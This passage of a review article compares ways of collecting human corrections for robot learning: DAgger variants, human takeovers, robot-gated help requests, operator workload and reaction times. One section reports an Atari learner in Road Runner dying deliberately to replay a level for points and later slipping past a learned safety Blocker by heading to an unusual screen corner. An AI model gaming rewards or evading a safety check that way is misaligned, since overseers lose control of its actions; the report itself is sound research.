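| 1,000 generated corrections, with the original ten mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 generated corrections, with new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

All these figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run, but the differences are still large. The extra demonstrations helped less because the person who gave the original ones could see the peg and went straight to it. A policy with a wrong reading can't do that, and the demonstrations don't show it how to search. Step 2 also mattered, because without it the training data contained only the ten mistakes that the operator happened to see.

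A generated correction helped less than a human one. On the assembly task, the success rate was 46% with 100 human takeovers and 24% with 100 generated corrections. It rose to 34% with 200 generated corrections, 70% with 1,000 and 88% with 5,000. Matching 100 human takeovers would therefore take between 200 and 1,000 generated corrections. But all the generated data came from ten human takeovers, which took 3.6 minutes to collect, compared with 29.9 minutes for the 100 human takeovers.

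The method relies on a recovery that works in one place also working in another. This is reasonable for rigid objects that stay where the robot leaves them, but less so for cloth or anything that moves by itself. Generating the data also requires the true object positions, and the robot needs some sign that it was wrong. In these tests, the simulator gave the policy the object's true position on contact, which a real touch sensor wouldn't do. With a cruder signal, such as the average position of the first contact, success fell by only 4 to 8 points on the two tasks tested.

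### Getting more from the same corrections

How much data a robot needs also depends on how it learns from that data. To compare training methods, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) removed the human operator in *SimPT*. Their system runs a vision-language-action model in simulation and saves the state of the scene as the task progresses. After a failure, a motion-planning program restarts from the saved state closest to completing the task. If the program can't finish from there, it tries an earlier state.

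They applied four methods to seven two-armed tasks. All four start from the same policy, trained on 50 demonstrations per task, and draw on the same recordings:

- HG-DAgger imitates the expert's corrections.
- RECAP trains a network to predict how well a run will turn out, then uses it to tell the policy which recorded actions were better than expected.
- DPO+SFT trains the policy to prefer the corrected movement to the failed one, alongside ordinary imitation.
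- FlowPRO does much the same, but limits how strong the preference can become.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler way of saving states, every 50 steps. Each figure below covers 1,400 test runs:

| Method | States saved by task progress | States saved every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| HG-DAgger | 82.1% | 80.2% |
| RECAP | 76.5% | 66.6% |
| FlowPRO | 71.9% | 76.1% |
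| DPO+SFT | 63.1% | 62.6% |

The simplest method did best with both sets of recordings. Changing where the corrections began altered the ranking of the other methods and shifted RECAP's result by almost ten points. Wang and colleagues suggest that RECAP's predictions were unreliable with so little data. The two preference methods create their preferred movements by interpolating towards the expert's path, without checking whether an object is in the way.

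This ranking may not hold for human operators. The program rescued 93–99% of the failed runs, so its corrections were worth imitating. *Q-OIL* found that human corrections are often no better than the robot's own actions, which makes imitation less of an advantage. The experiment also had no control with extra demonstrations, so it compares ways of using corrections but doesn't show how much the corrections themselves contributed.

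The researchers then improved RECAP by predicting each run's outcome with a network that hadn't trained on that run, and by smoothing the predictions over time. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 76.5% to 79.4%. They also tested both versions on a real robot that had to plug in a network cable, with people giving the demonstrations and corrections. Both versions trained on 1,672 recorded runs, 802 of which included takeovers. The original version succeeded in 18 of 25 test scenarios, and the improved one in the same 18 and six more.

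## The work each method asks of people

An hour of operator time may mean steering a robot arm without a break, or watching one that rarely needs help. DAgger, DART and takeovers combine at least six kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Where it occurs | What studies have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Usually the start of every method, and all of DART | Time, workload questionnaires |
| Labelling without control | DAgger | Accuracy of the labels |
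| Resisting noise | DART | How often the operator succeeds |
| Watching | Human-gated takeover | Time, mental demand, frustration |
| Taking over | Human-gated and robot-gated takeover | Time, steps, workload questionnaires |
| Switching between tasks | Mainly robot-gated takeover | Number of switches, score on a second task |

Studies usually measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), people demonstrated three tasks by remote control and rated each item on a 21-point scale. The six ratings totaled 76.9 on average for stacking a tower and 51.5 for laying out laundry. Since the task alone can raise the score by half, comparing a demonstration score from one study with a takeover score from another wouldn't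 show which method is harder.

Nobody seems to have used such a questionnaire for DAgger's labelling or DART's noise. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) argue that labelling constantly while the policy drives easily exhausts a person, but their expert was a program. The 2016 study of retroactive labels showed that people label inconsistently, but this doesn't show that they find the work tiring.

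### Few corrections, constant watching

The main objection to human-gated takeover is that the operator has to watch the whole time, even if the robot needs only a few corrections. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience taught a robot arm to hang up mugs, with 25 runs in each of three rounds. In the first round, they controlled the arm for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%, and 40–55% of each operator's runs needed no takeover.

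At 11.8%, an operator watches for about seven and a half minutes for every minute of correcting.

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this passive monitoring from the active work of operating the robot, and reduces only the operating work, so a person still has to watch. The operator gives a single demonstration. A program then finds the object in a new camera image, shifts the demonstrated path to match, and performs most of the remaining demonstrations. During later training, control switches at random between this program and the policy, as in DAgger's original mixture, but for a whole chunk of actions at a time. The person takes over only when the robot is about to fail. The paper reports 9 to 10 times less operating work than ordinary takeover methods, with similar success, and a lower workload in a user study.

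Robot-gated methods try to remove the watching by having an algorithm, the gate, call the operator when it predicts trouble.

### Gates that predict disagreement

SafeDAgger, the method that Zhang and Cho proposed, trains a classifier alongside the policy:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the computer trains a first policy.
2. At each recorded state, the computer compares the policy's steering with the expert's. It marks the state "unsafe" if the squared difference exceeds a threshold τ.
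3. The classifier learns to predict this mark from the camera image, without knowing the expert's action.
4. In the next run, the policy drives where the classifier predicts "safe", and the expert drives elsewhere.
5. The "unsafe" states and the expert's actions join the training data, and both networks train again.

For example, if steering runs from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.01, a state counts as unsafe when the two commands differ by more than 0.1. In a racing simulator with a program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed fewer labels than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash.

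"Safe" here only means "similar to the expert". *ThriftyDAgger* points out that a large difference from the expert may be harmless while a gripper moves through open space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use disagreement among several policies as a sign of doubt. Each policy proposes an action, and the computer calculates the mean and the standard deviation σ. The robot may act only if

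|expert's action − mean action| ≤ Δ and σ ≤ σ_max

where Δ and σ_max are thresholds. If five networks propose steering commands of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, then σ is about 0.06, which passes the second test if σ_max is 0.1. The weakness of this test is that networks trained on similar data can agree on the same mistake.

EnsembleDAgger's first test requires the expert's action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes. The full rule may make training safer, but it doesn't save the operator any work. Later studies that use EnsembleDAgger as a robot-gated method drop the first test and call the expert when σ is high.

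### Two thresholds to prevent flickering

SafeDAgger's classifier also decides when to return control to the robot. If its prediction stays near the threshold, control can switch back and forth every few steps. Hoque and colleagues designed LazyDAgger to prevent this. It calls the operator when the predicted difference exceeds one threshold, but returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower one. While the operator is in control, LazyDAgger compares the operator's action with the one the policy would have taken, instead of predicting the difference. It also adds DART-style noise to the operator's actions during training.

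Under LazyDAgger's burden formula, where L is the time for one switch, ten takeovers of two steps each require 20L + 20 steps of the operator's time, while two takeovers of ten steps each require 4L + 20. If L = 5, the totals are 120 and 40 steps.

Hoque and colleagues tested the gates with a human operator and a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. The policy was no longer learning, so the test measured only how well the gates used the operator's help. These are totals for ten trials:

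| Gate | Successes | Switches | Operator actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

The burdens are 53L + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21L + 43 for LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger's is lower when L exceeds 0.28, far less time than the operator needs for one action. In three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as the expert, LazyDAgger reduced switching by 46–79%.

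### Novelty, risk and a budget

ThriftyDAgger calls the operator when a state is novel or risky. A state is novel if five policies disagree about what to do there, as in EnsembleDAgger. It is risky if the current policy probably can't finish the task from there, even if the situation is familiar. A separate network, trained on earlier runs, estimates how likely the policy is to reach the goal. The robot takes back control when the action it would take is close to the operator's and the risk is low.

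The user sets a budget for calls to the human, and the computer uses it to set thresholds for novelty and risk. With a budget of 1%, it sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited would exceed it. Because exceeding either threshold can trigger a call, the total can approach 2%. In a simulated task where the robot had to thread a ring over a peg, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

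The budget limits how often the system calls, but not how long the operator stays in control. One human operator trained the peg policy with each method for 10,000 steps:

| Method | Takeovers | Operator steps | Training runs completed | Success without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |
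| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy with fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger, but the operator was in control 42% of the time, compared with 17% for HG-DAgger. Its policy therefore learned from 2.4 times as many corrective labels, which may explain some of its lead. On a block-stacking task, HG-DAgger had a slightly higher success rate, 56% compared with 52% for ThriftyDAgger.

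### Ten people, three robots and a memory game

The user study in *ThriftyDAgger* is the best test of whether a gate frees people for other work. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task. With the three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime sounded, then helped the robot that needed it. If several robots needed help, the robots waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, the participants didn't play the game, because they had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in. Everyone used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method.

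| Method | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Takeovers | Operator actions | Seconds operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | No game | 10.6 | 198.0 | 533 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 415 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 365 |

The paper summarises these results as gains of 58% in human performance and 80% in robot performance over the next best method. Human performance is measured in card pairs, which rose from 20.9 with LazyDAgger to 33.0. Robot performance is measured in completed tasks, which rose from 5.1 with both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger to 9.2. The robots had human help with these tasks, so the 80% gain doesn't show how well the policies worked alone after training.

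Most of the gain in the card game probably came from having more time to play. Subtracting the operating time from the total leaves about 260 seconds with ThriftyDAgger, a third more than the 194 with LazyDAgger. Participants also found about 18% more pairs per spare minute with ThriftyDAgger, perhaps because the robots interrupted them less.

At the end, participants rated mental demand and frustration, two items from NASA-TLX, from 1 to 5. They rated both lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger, and were frustrated that SafeDAgger kept calling them back for very similar situations. The ratings don't show whether watching a single robot would be as unpleasant, and HG-DAgger might look even worse if people also had to do a second task.

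### Sharing a few people among many robots

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended robot-gated help to a fleet. They measure return on human effort:

(people / robots) × total reward / (1 + human time)

In the experiments, each success earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in units of 100 steps. If 10 people supervise 100 robots, and the robots complete 2,000 tasks with 40,000 steps of human help, the return is (10/100) × 2,000 / (400 + 1), or about 0.5. With only 20,000 steps of help, the return would be about 1.0. Time that people spend watching or waiting doesn't count as human time.

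At each step, Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score. A person who is helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, and each free person goes to the highest-priority robot that nobody is helping. In the version that worked best, robots that have fallen or got stuck come first, then robots whose policies disagree, then robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, people leave fallen robots where they are and spend their time teaching, since a robot with a poor policy would soon fall again.

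When 10 programs supervised 100 simulated robots, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. When two people supervised four real arms pushing a cube to a target, it did only slightly better. Hoque, Chen and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a less useful signal with human teachers. If two pushes are equally good, people may choose either, so the robot seems uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

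The simulations also assume that people can move between robots instantly and always understand the situation they find. Real supervisors need time and effort to do both, which LazyDAgger was designed to reduce, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

### Gates that follow the operator's judgement

A gate with fixed thresholds can keep triggering requests for help in situations the policy has already learned to handle. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead trains a gate to estimate when an expert would step in. A network learns a score of −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the policy's action where the two differ enough. Value updates, like those in reinforcement learning, spread these scores to earlier steps, so the gate can trigger a request before the dangerous moment. It does so when the score is above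 95% of the scores on states the robot visited earlier. As the policy comes to match the expert, fewer actions get a +1 and requests become rarer.

Two examples show how a gate based on disagreement can be wrong. When a car ahead swerved suddenly, the disagreement stayed below the threshold, although an expert would have taken over. Later, the gate triggered a request for help on a curve that the policy could handle.

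Cai and colleagues compared the methods in a driving simulator, using a program as the expert. They limited each method to 2,000 steps of expert attention. For HG-DAgger, that included every step the expert spent watching.

| Method | Labels | Total steps driven | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger, disagreement only | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
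| Adaptive intervention mechanism | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert itself succeeded in 84% of drives. This comparison counts watching as part of the expert's work under HG-DAgger, but weights a step of watching the same as a step of driving. The adaptive method also drove nearly four times as many steps as HG-DAgger, most of them unwatched. That is easy to do in a simulator, but someone would need to be responsible for a real car.

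### Watching for progress

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, base the gate on the task instead of the policy. A large pretrained model looks at the camera images and the written instruction, and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. The gate calls the operator in either of two cases:

- progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 steps, and by at least 0.05, as when the robot drops an object
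- progress shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp

The second case resembles how people timed their takeovers in *Q-OIL*. The gate doesn't depend on the policy's internal workings, so it can stay the same when the policy changes. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık chose the gate's settings in simulation and used them unchanged on a real arm.

There, a human operator corrected a vision-language-action model over two rounds. Diff-DAgger, one of the comparison methods, measures uncertainty by how poorly a diffusion policy reconstructs its own proposed action. The table gives success without help, over 20 test runs:

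| Task | Before | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | Reward-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking two blocks | 65% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Moving bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

A gap of ten points is two runs, so the order of the methods on any one task is uncertain.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık observed that the two older gates often called during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds, whereas theirs rarely did. Their figures allow a rough check. They define return on human effort for these tests as

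success rate with help available / (1 + share of runs with a takeover)

For the first policy on the basket task, ThriftyDAgger's return was 0.526. With 20 runs, only 1 / (1 + 18/20) gives this figure, so its gate called for a human in 18 runs. Reward-DAgger's return of 0.588 means its gate did so in 14. The policy could complete 15 of the 20 runs by itself. If all these figures describe the same runs, ThriftyDAgger interrupted 13 of those 15 and Reward-DAgger interrupted nine. By the last round, Reward-DAgger interrupted only four of the 18 runs the policy could complete. This supports the criticism of ThriftyDAgger, but "rarely" understates how often Reward-DAgger's gate interrupted such runs in the first round.

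This version of return on human effort can also reward a robot for not calling for help. If a robot calls for help in 40% of runs and succeeds in 90%, its return is 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64. A robot that never calls and succeeds in 64% of runs gets the same score, even if its failures cause damage.

### What a gate can miss

Letting a gate decide when to call the operator saves attention but allows some failures that a watching operator would have prevented. In the peg experiment, the operator who watched continuously completed all 83 training runs, whereas 10 of 86 runs failed with ThriftyDAgger's gate and 30 of 67 failed with LazyDAgger's. In the cloth experiment, LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because its gate didn't call the operator even though the policy's action was far from what the operator would have done.

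Even an accurate gate can interrupt many successful runs when failures are rare. In simulation, Reward-DAgger's best settings reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone) of at least 0.96. Suppose a gate gets 96% of both right, and the policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. The gate catches 48 failures, misses two, and interrupts 38 successful runs, so almost half of its interruptions are false alarms. Raising the threshold would lead to fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

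A correct call for help can also come too late. Reward-DAgger calls only once there is evidence of a failure, and Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık say a robot may keep missing a grasp for several seconds before then. They consider this a limitation where the risks are high or the damage is hard to undo. A car could leave the road in that time, though the delay matters little when a robot is handling a marker and a cup.

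A possible compromise is to use the gate as an alarm and leave the decision to a person. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a user study of this kind. Participants followed an exploring robot on a map while checking its labels for the objects it had found. When an alert came, they decided whether the robot needed help. This lets people ignore false alarms, but it still takes some of their attention.

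### Has anyone asked the users?

No study appears to have had the same people try DAgger, DART and takeovers, so nobody knows which method non-experts would prefer. *ReIL*'s claim that takeovers are more convenient has not been tested directly.

Existing preference studies don't compare DAgger, DART and human takeover. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), participants said whether guiding the arm by hand, using a joystick or making gestures felt easiest, and which they would choose again. The same questions would suit a comparison of DAgger, DART and takeovers.

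The 14 novices in the study by Smith and colleagues finished tasks faster with blended control than with ordinary takeovers, and spent fewer steps intervening. It is unclear from their NASA-TLX workload scores whether blending felt like less work. The Bayes factor was 0.54, meaning the data were about twice as likely if there was no difference, and the researchers treat anything between a third and three as inconclusive. Blending also made the changes of control measurably smoother, but the evidence suggested that participants didn't notice.

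The claim that takeover is easier for people is more plausible in comparison with DAgger than with DART. People label poorly when their actions don't affect the robot. *ThriftyDAgger*'s participants also disliked constant switching, which DAgger would make much worse by randomly mixing human and robot control. DART's operators have to counteract the noise added to their actions, but they never have to monitor a robot that is performing well.

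## Safety while the robot is still learning

To collect corrections, a robot has to enter states that a careful operator would avoid, so every method involves some danger during training. The methods differ in who or what controls the robot in those states and whether anyone can stop it.

In DAgger's simplest form, an unfinished policy moves the robot, and the person labelling its states can't stop it. Goecks and colleagues point out that safety therefore isn't guaranteed. Using the expert's action at random, with probability β, gives only limited protection, because chance decides whether a driver's command takes effect, even when the car is about to hit something. Kelly and colleagues note that keeping β high for longer makes collection safer but brings the method closer to behaviour cloning. They aren't sure that any value of β gives a satisfactory balance.

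DART keeps the expert in charge. Its noise reduced the simulated humanoid expert's reward by only 5% during collection, while DAgger's runs lost over 80%. The noise is still dangerous because it is just as strong next to something fragile as in open space. Gaussian noise also produces an occasional large jolt. In a one-minute run at ten steps per second, the noise in one control would exceed three standard deviations once or twice. Capping the noise would prevent such jolts, but even small disturbances can topple a stack of cubes.

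With takeovers, the operator can stop the policy at any time, but the policy keeps acting until they do.

### Whether the operator has time

A takeover prevents a failure only if

noticing + deciding + acting + recovering < time until the failure

where "recovering" is the time the robot needs to get back to safety once the operator has control. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, which warns that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. Their own experiment didn't test this limit, because the reported collisions come from testing the trained policies, not from collecting the data.

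Research on automated driving gives an idea of how long people take to assume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews studies in which a car asks the driver to take over. Takeover time is measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Some drivers usually take much longer than average, so a system designed for the average would leave them too little time.

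Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance until the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | 11.4 m | 21.4 m |
| 2.72 s | 27.2 m | 37.2 m |

The parked cars in the HG-DAgger experiment were about 30 metres apart. At this speed, the driver who reacts faster could stop within that distance, but the slower one would cover most of it before touching the controls. At twice the speed, the slower driver would travel 54 metres before reacting and another 40 before stopping.

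An HG-DAgger operator could respond faster than these drivers, because the operator is supposed to be watching and some of the drivers were doing something else when the request came. The operator could also respond more slowly, because the drivers had an alarm and the operator has to notice the problem unaided.

A driver who has started to turn the wheel also may not yet have the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. In a simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the automation reached its limit in a bend. The drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel, and none of the 32 stayed in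 their lane.

An alarm, like a robot-gated request for help, is useful only if it comes early enough. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that warnings came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

### Failures without a warning

An HG-DAgger operator faces something closest to a silent failure, in which the automation goes wrong without an alarm. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had 20 people supervise a simulated car in a bend. When the car began to drift, the participants had to take over before it left the road.

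If A is the time the car would take to leave the road without a takeover, the average time left when people took over was about

0.33 + 0.36 × A seconds

People took over after 0.95 seconds when A = 2, with 1.05 seconds to spare, and after 3.51 seconds when A = 6, with 2.49 seconds to spare. They used almost two-thirds of the extra time before acting, so a slower failure adds less safety than the extra time suggests.

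The participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but they had nearly 200 trials in about an hour and knew that the car would drift. From these results, Mole and colleagues predicted that drivers would respond too late in 1.3% of failures with A = 2, or 4.4% if they were also doing a memory task. They then added one second to each response time, roughly the difference other studies have found between people's first takeover and later ones. With this delay, more than 75% of failures on two typical bends, with A = 1.6 and A = 2.7, would take the car off the road.

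Early in training, an HG-DAgger operator resembles these participants, because the policy fails often and the operator expects it to. Later failures surprise the operator more.

### Watching a robot that rarely fails

People also get worse at watching the longer they do it. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the monitoring demanding and stressful.

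A follow-up study asked 60 licensed drivers to spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Even in the first ten minutes, accuracy was at best about 88 percent, so drivers missed at least roughly one hazard in eight. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) report in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* that vigilance declines more steeply when the car drives itself than when a person drives.

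McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 articles on attention in partly automated cars. Attention tends to decline more when the task is undemanding and events are rare, while frequent events may keep people alert. The evidence is mixed, however. Some experiments found no significant slowing in drivers' responses, perhaps because the test itself gave them something to do.

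As the policy improves, takeovers become rarer, and the operator is probably less ready for the next one. This is an inference from the driving studies, which involved similar conditions but didn't follow a policy through training.

Training doesn't necessarily get more dangerous overall if the operator misses a larger share of failures as the policy improves. Suppose a policy fails 60 times an hour at first and the operator misses 5% of the failures, so three go uncorrected. If it later fails six times an hour and the operator misses 20%, only 1.2 go uncorrected. The total would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the failure rate fell. The greater risk is that a team sees few takeovers and responds by raising the robot's speed or letting it work near people, just when the operator is least prepared.

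Shorter shifts might help. McWilliams and Ward report that most of the decline in ordinary vigilance tasks happens in the first 15 minutes. Robot arm experiments also often pause between runs while somebody resets the objects, so results from a 40-minute drive may overstate the problem in these experiments.

### Blocking actions before they happen

One way to avoid the race against time is to make the robot wait for approval. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with reinforcement learning in three Atari games:

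1. The learner proposes an action, and a person checks it before the game carries it out.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty.
3. The computer records which actions the person blocked, and trains a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions.
4. The Blocker replaces the person and stays in place for the rest of training.

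Two of the researchers watched the learner for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down. They chose catastrophes that the learner could still avoid at the last moment. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The learner caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a learner that had previously been trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

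Penalties without blocking didn't work as well. The learner still caused occasional catastrophes, apparently because it forgot how bad they were once they became rare. In Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, even after it had mastered the game. This is a reason to keep some safeguard in place after the takeovers stop.

The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but a well-timed death let the learner repeat that level and score more points. An early Blocker prevented these deaths at first. After 16 million frames, the learner began going to the top right corner of the screen, where the Coyote caught it. The corner looked different from most of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to block the move. Deaths rose almost to the level seen without any oversight.

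Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. One death every 10,000 frames would still be unacceptable if each were a serious accident.

They estimate the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The ratio of 166 was low because the untrained learner attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, the ratio rose to about 100,000. Starting with such a learner would have required 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching, which is roughly 330 eight-hour shifts to teach one simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

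As the policy improves, it fails less often, so it becomes harder to collect the examples of failure needed to train an automatic replacement for the operator. The method also needs a task that can wait for a person's decision, which is often possible for a robot arm between movements but not for a moving car.

### Showing the operator what comes next

In PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), the system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, a headset shows the operator the robot's next 30 planned actions as coloured paths in the workspace. At 20 actions per second, the paths cover 1.5 seconds of movement. If a path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger to take over before the robot reaches that point.

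The policy makes a new plan every half-second, so the operator gets up to 1.5 seconds' warning of an error at the far end of a plan, but almost none of an error at the start of a new one. Even 1.5 seconds is shorter than the 2.72 seconds drivers take to react on average, although an operator who is already holding the controller probably reacts faster.

PHIL also changes the training. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps making plans without carrying them out. For each rejected plan, the computer trains the policy to prefer what the robot actually did next.

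In tests on four real tasks, with human operators and five correction episodes per condition, PHIL raised average success from HG-DAgger's 44.0% to 70.3% with a diffusion policy. With a vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, it raised success from 57.8% to 76.9%. These comparisons changed both the timing of the takeovers and the training method. A further experiment separated the two, using the fewest initial demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

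| Corrections | Imitation only | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two episodes with the preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

The preview made little difference when the policy simply imitated the corrections, and it lowered success on towel folding. It helped much more when combined with preference training. The mixed data worked almost as well with plain imitation, perhaps because it included examples of both avoiding errors and recovering from them, but it ruined the preference training.

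The preview had a clearer effect on needless movements. In 120 successful runs, policies that imitated ordinary takeovers made 214 recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, compared with 21 for policies that imitated takeovers made with the preview.

None of this measures safety during data collection. The researchers didn't report how much earlier operators took over with the preview, or whether the preview prevented any collisions or damage. An operator wearing the headset still has to keep watching, so the preview may give them more time to react without making them more alert.

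## Reliability and oversight of the trained policy

Human corrections can make a policy fail less often when it runs without human help, and they can help people predict when it will fail. One doesn't guarantee the other. A policy that rarely fails but gives no warning may be harder to supervise than one that fails more often but predictably.

### Robots that learn on the job

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, introduced Sirius, a system that trains a robot while it works. An operator watches and takes over when necessary, so the robot completes every task, and a new policy trains on the recordings in the meantime. Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four classes and fixes each one's share of the training:

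| Class of step | Share of the training |
|---|---|
| Operator's steps during takeovers | Half |
| Robot's last 15 steps before a takeover | None |
| Steps from the initial demonstrations | Same as their share of the recordings |
| Robot's other steps | The remainder |

A step's weight is its class's share of the training divided by that class's share of the recordings. If takeovers make up 10% of the recordings and half of the training, each takeover step counts five times as much as it would without weighting. The researchers left out the 15 steps before each takeover because their operator took about two seconds to react. Intervention-weighted regression also gives takeovers half of the training, but keeps the steps just before them.

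Sirius was tested on a real robot arm that had to fit gears onto shafts and pack coffee pods into a drawer. Each policy started with 30 demonstrations and went through three rounds of takeovers. A round ended when the operator had supplied a third as many steps as the demonstrations contained, so the amount of human data doubled by the end. Without human help, the final policies had a 27% higher success rate than those trained with intervention-weighted regression. That figure comes from 32 test runs of one trained policy per method and task, with one operator per task.

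The experiment didn't include a policy trained on the same amount of extra data in the form of ordinary demonstrations, so it doesn't separate the effect of corrections from that of more data. Some evidence comes from a test of data storage on two simulated tasks, in which Liu and colleagues kept only 500 of the recorded runs, out of more than 3,000 on one task and 1,600 on the other. When they kept the runs with the most takeovers, the policy did at least as well as one trained on everything. Four other ways of choosing the 500 runs didn't achieve this. The runs with few or no takeovers evidently added little.

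A later version, Sirius-Fleet, trains one policy for many tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, started with 50 demonstrations per task and collected 100 runs per task in each of three rounds, with five operators. Success without help rose by 13% on 12 simulated tasks and by 45% on 10 real ones. With an alarm that called an operator, the robot and operator together succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings.

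### Larger models and more robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has combined takeovers with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using a method called RECAP. A person marks each run as a success or a failure, and a second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP tags each recorded action as "positive" or "negative" according to whether it turned out better than this network had predicted. The policy trains on all the actions with their tags, and when deployed it always receives the "positive" tag.

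Operators' actions during takeovers always get a positive tag, which assumes that experts correct well. That assumption is questionable, because *Q-OIL* found that the human action was better in only about half to two-thirds of corrections.

The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry. Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task, they failed about half as often at espresso and varied laundry, and completed more than twice as many tasks per hour. One policy made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

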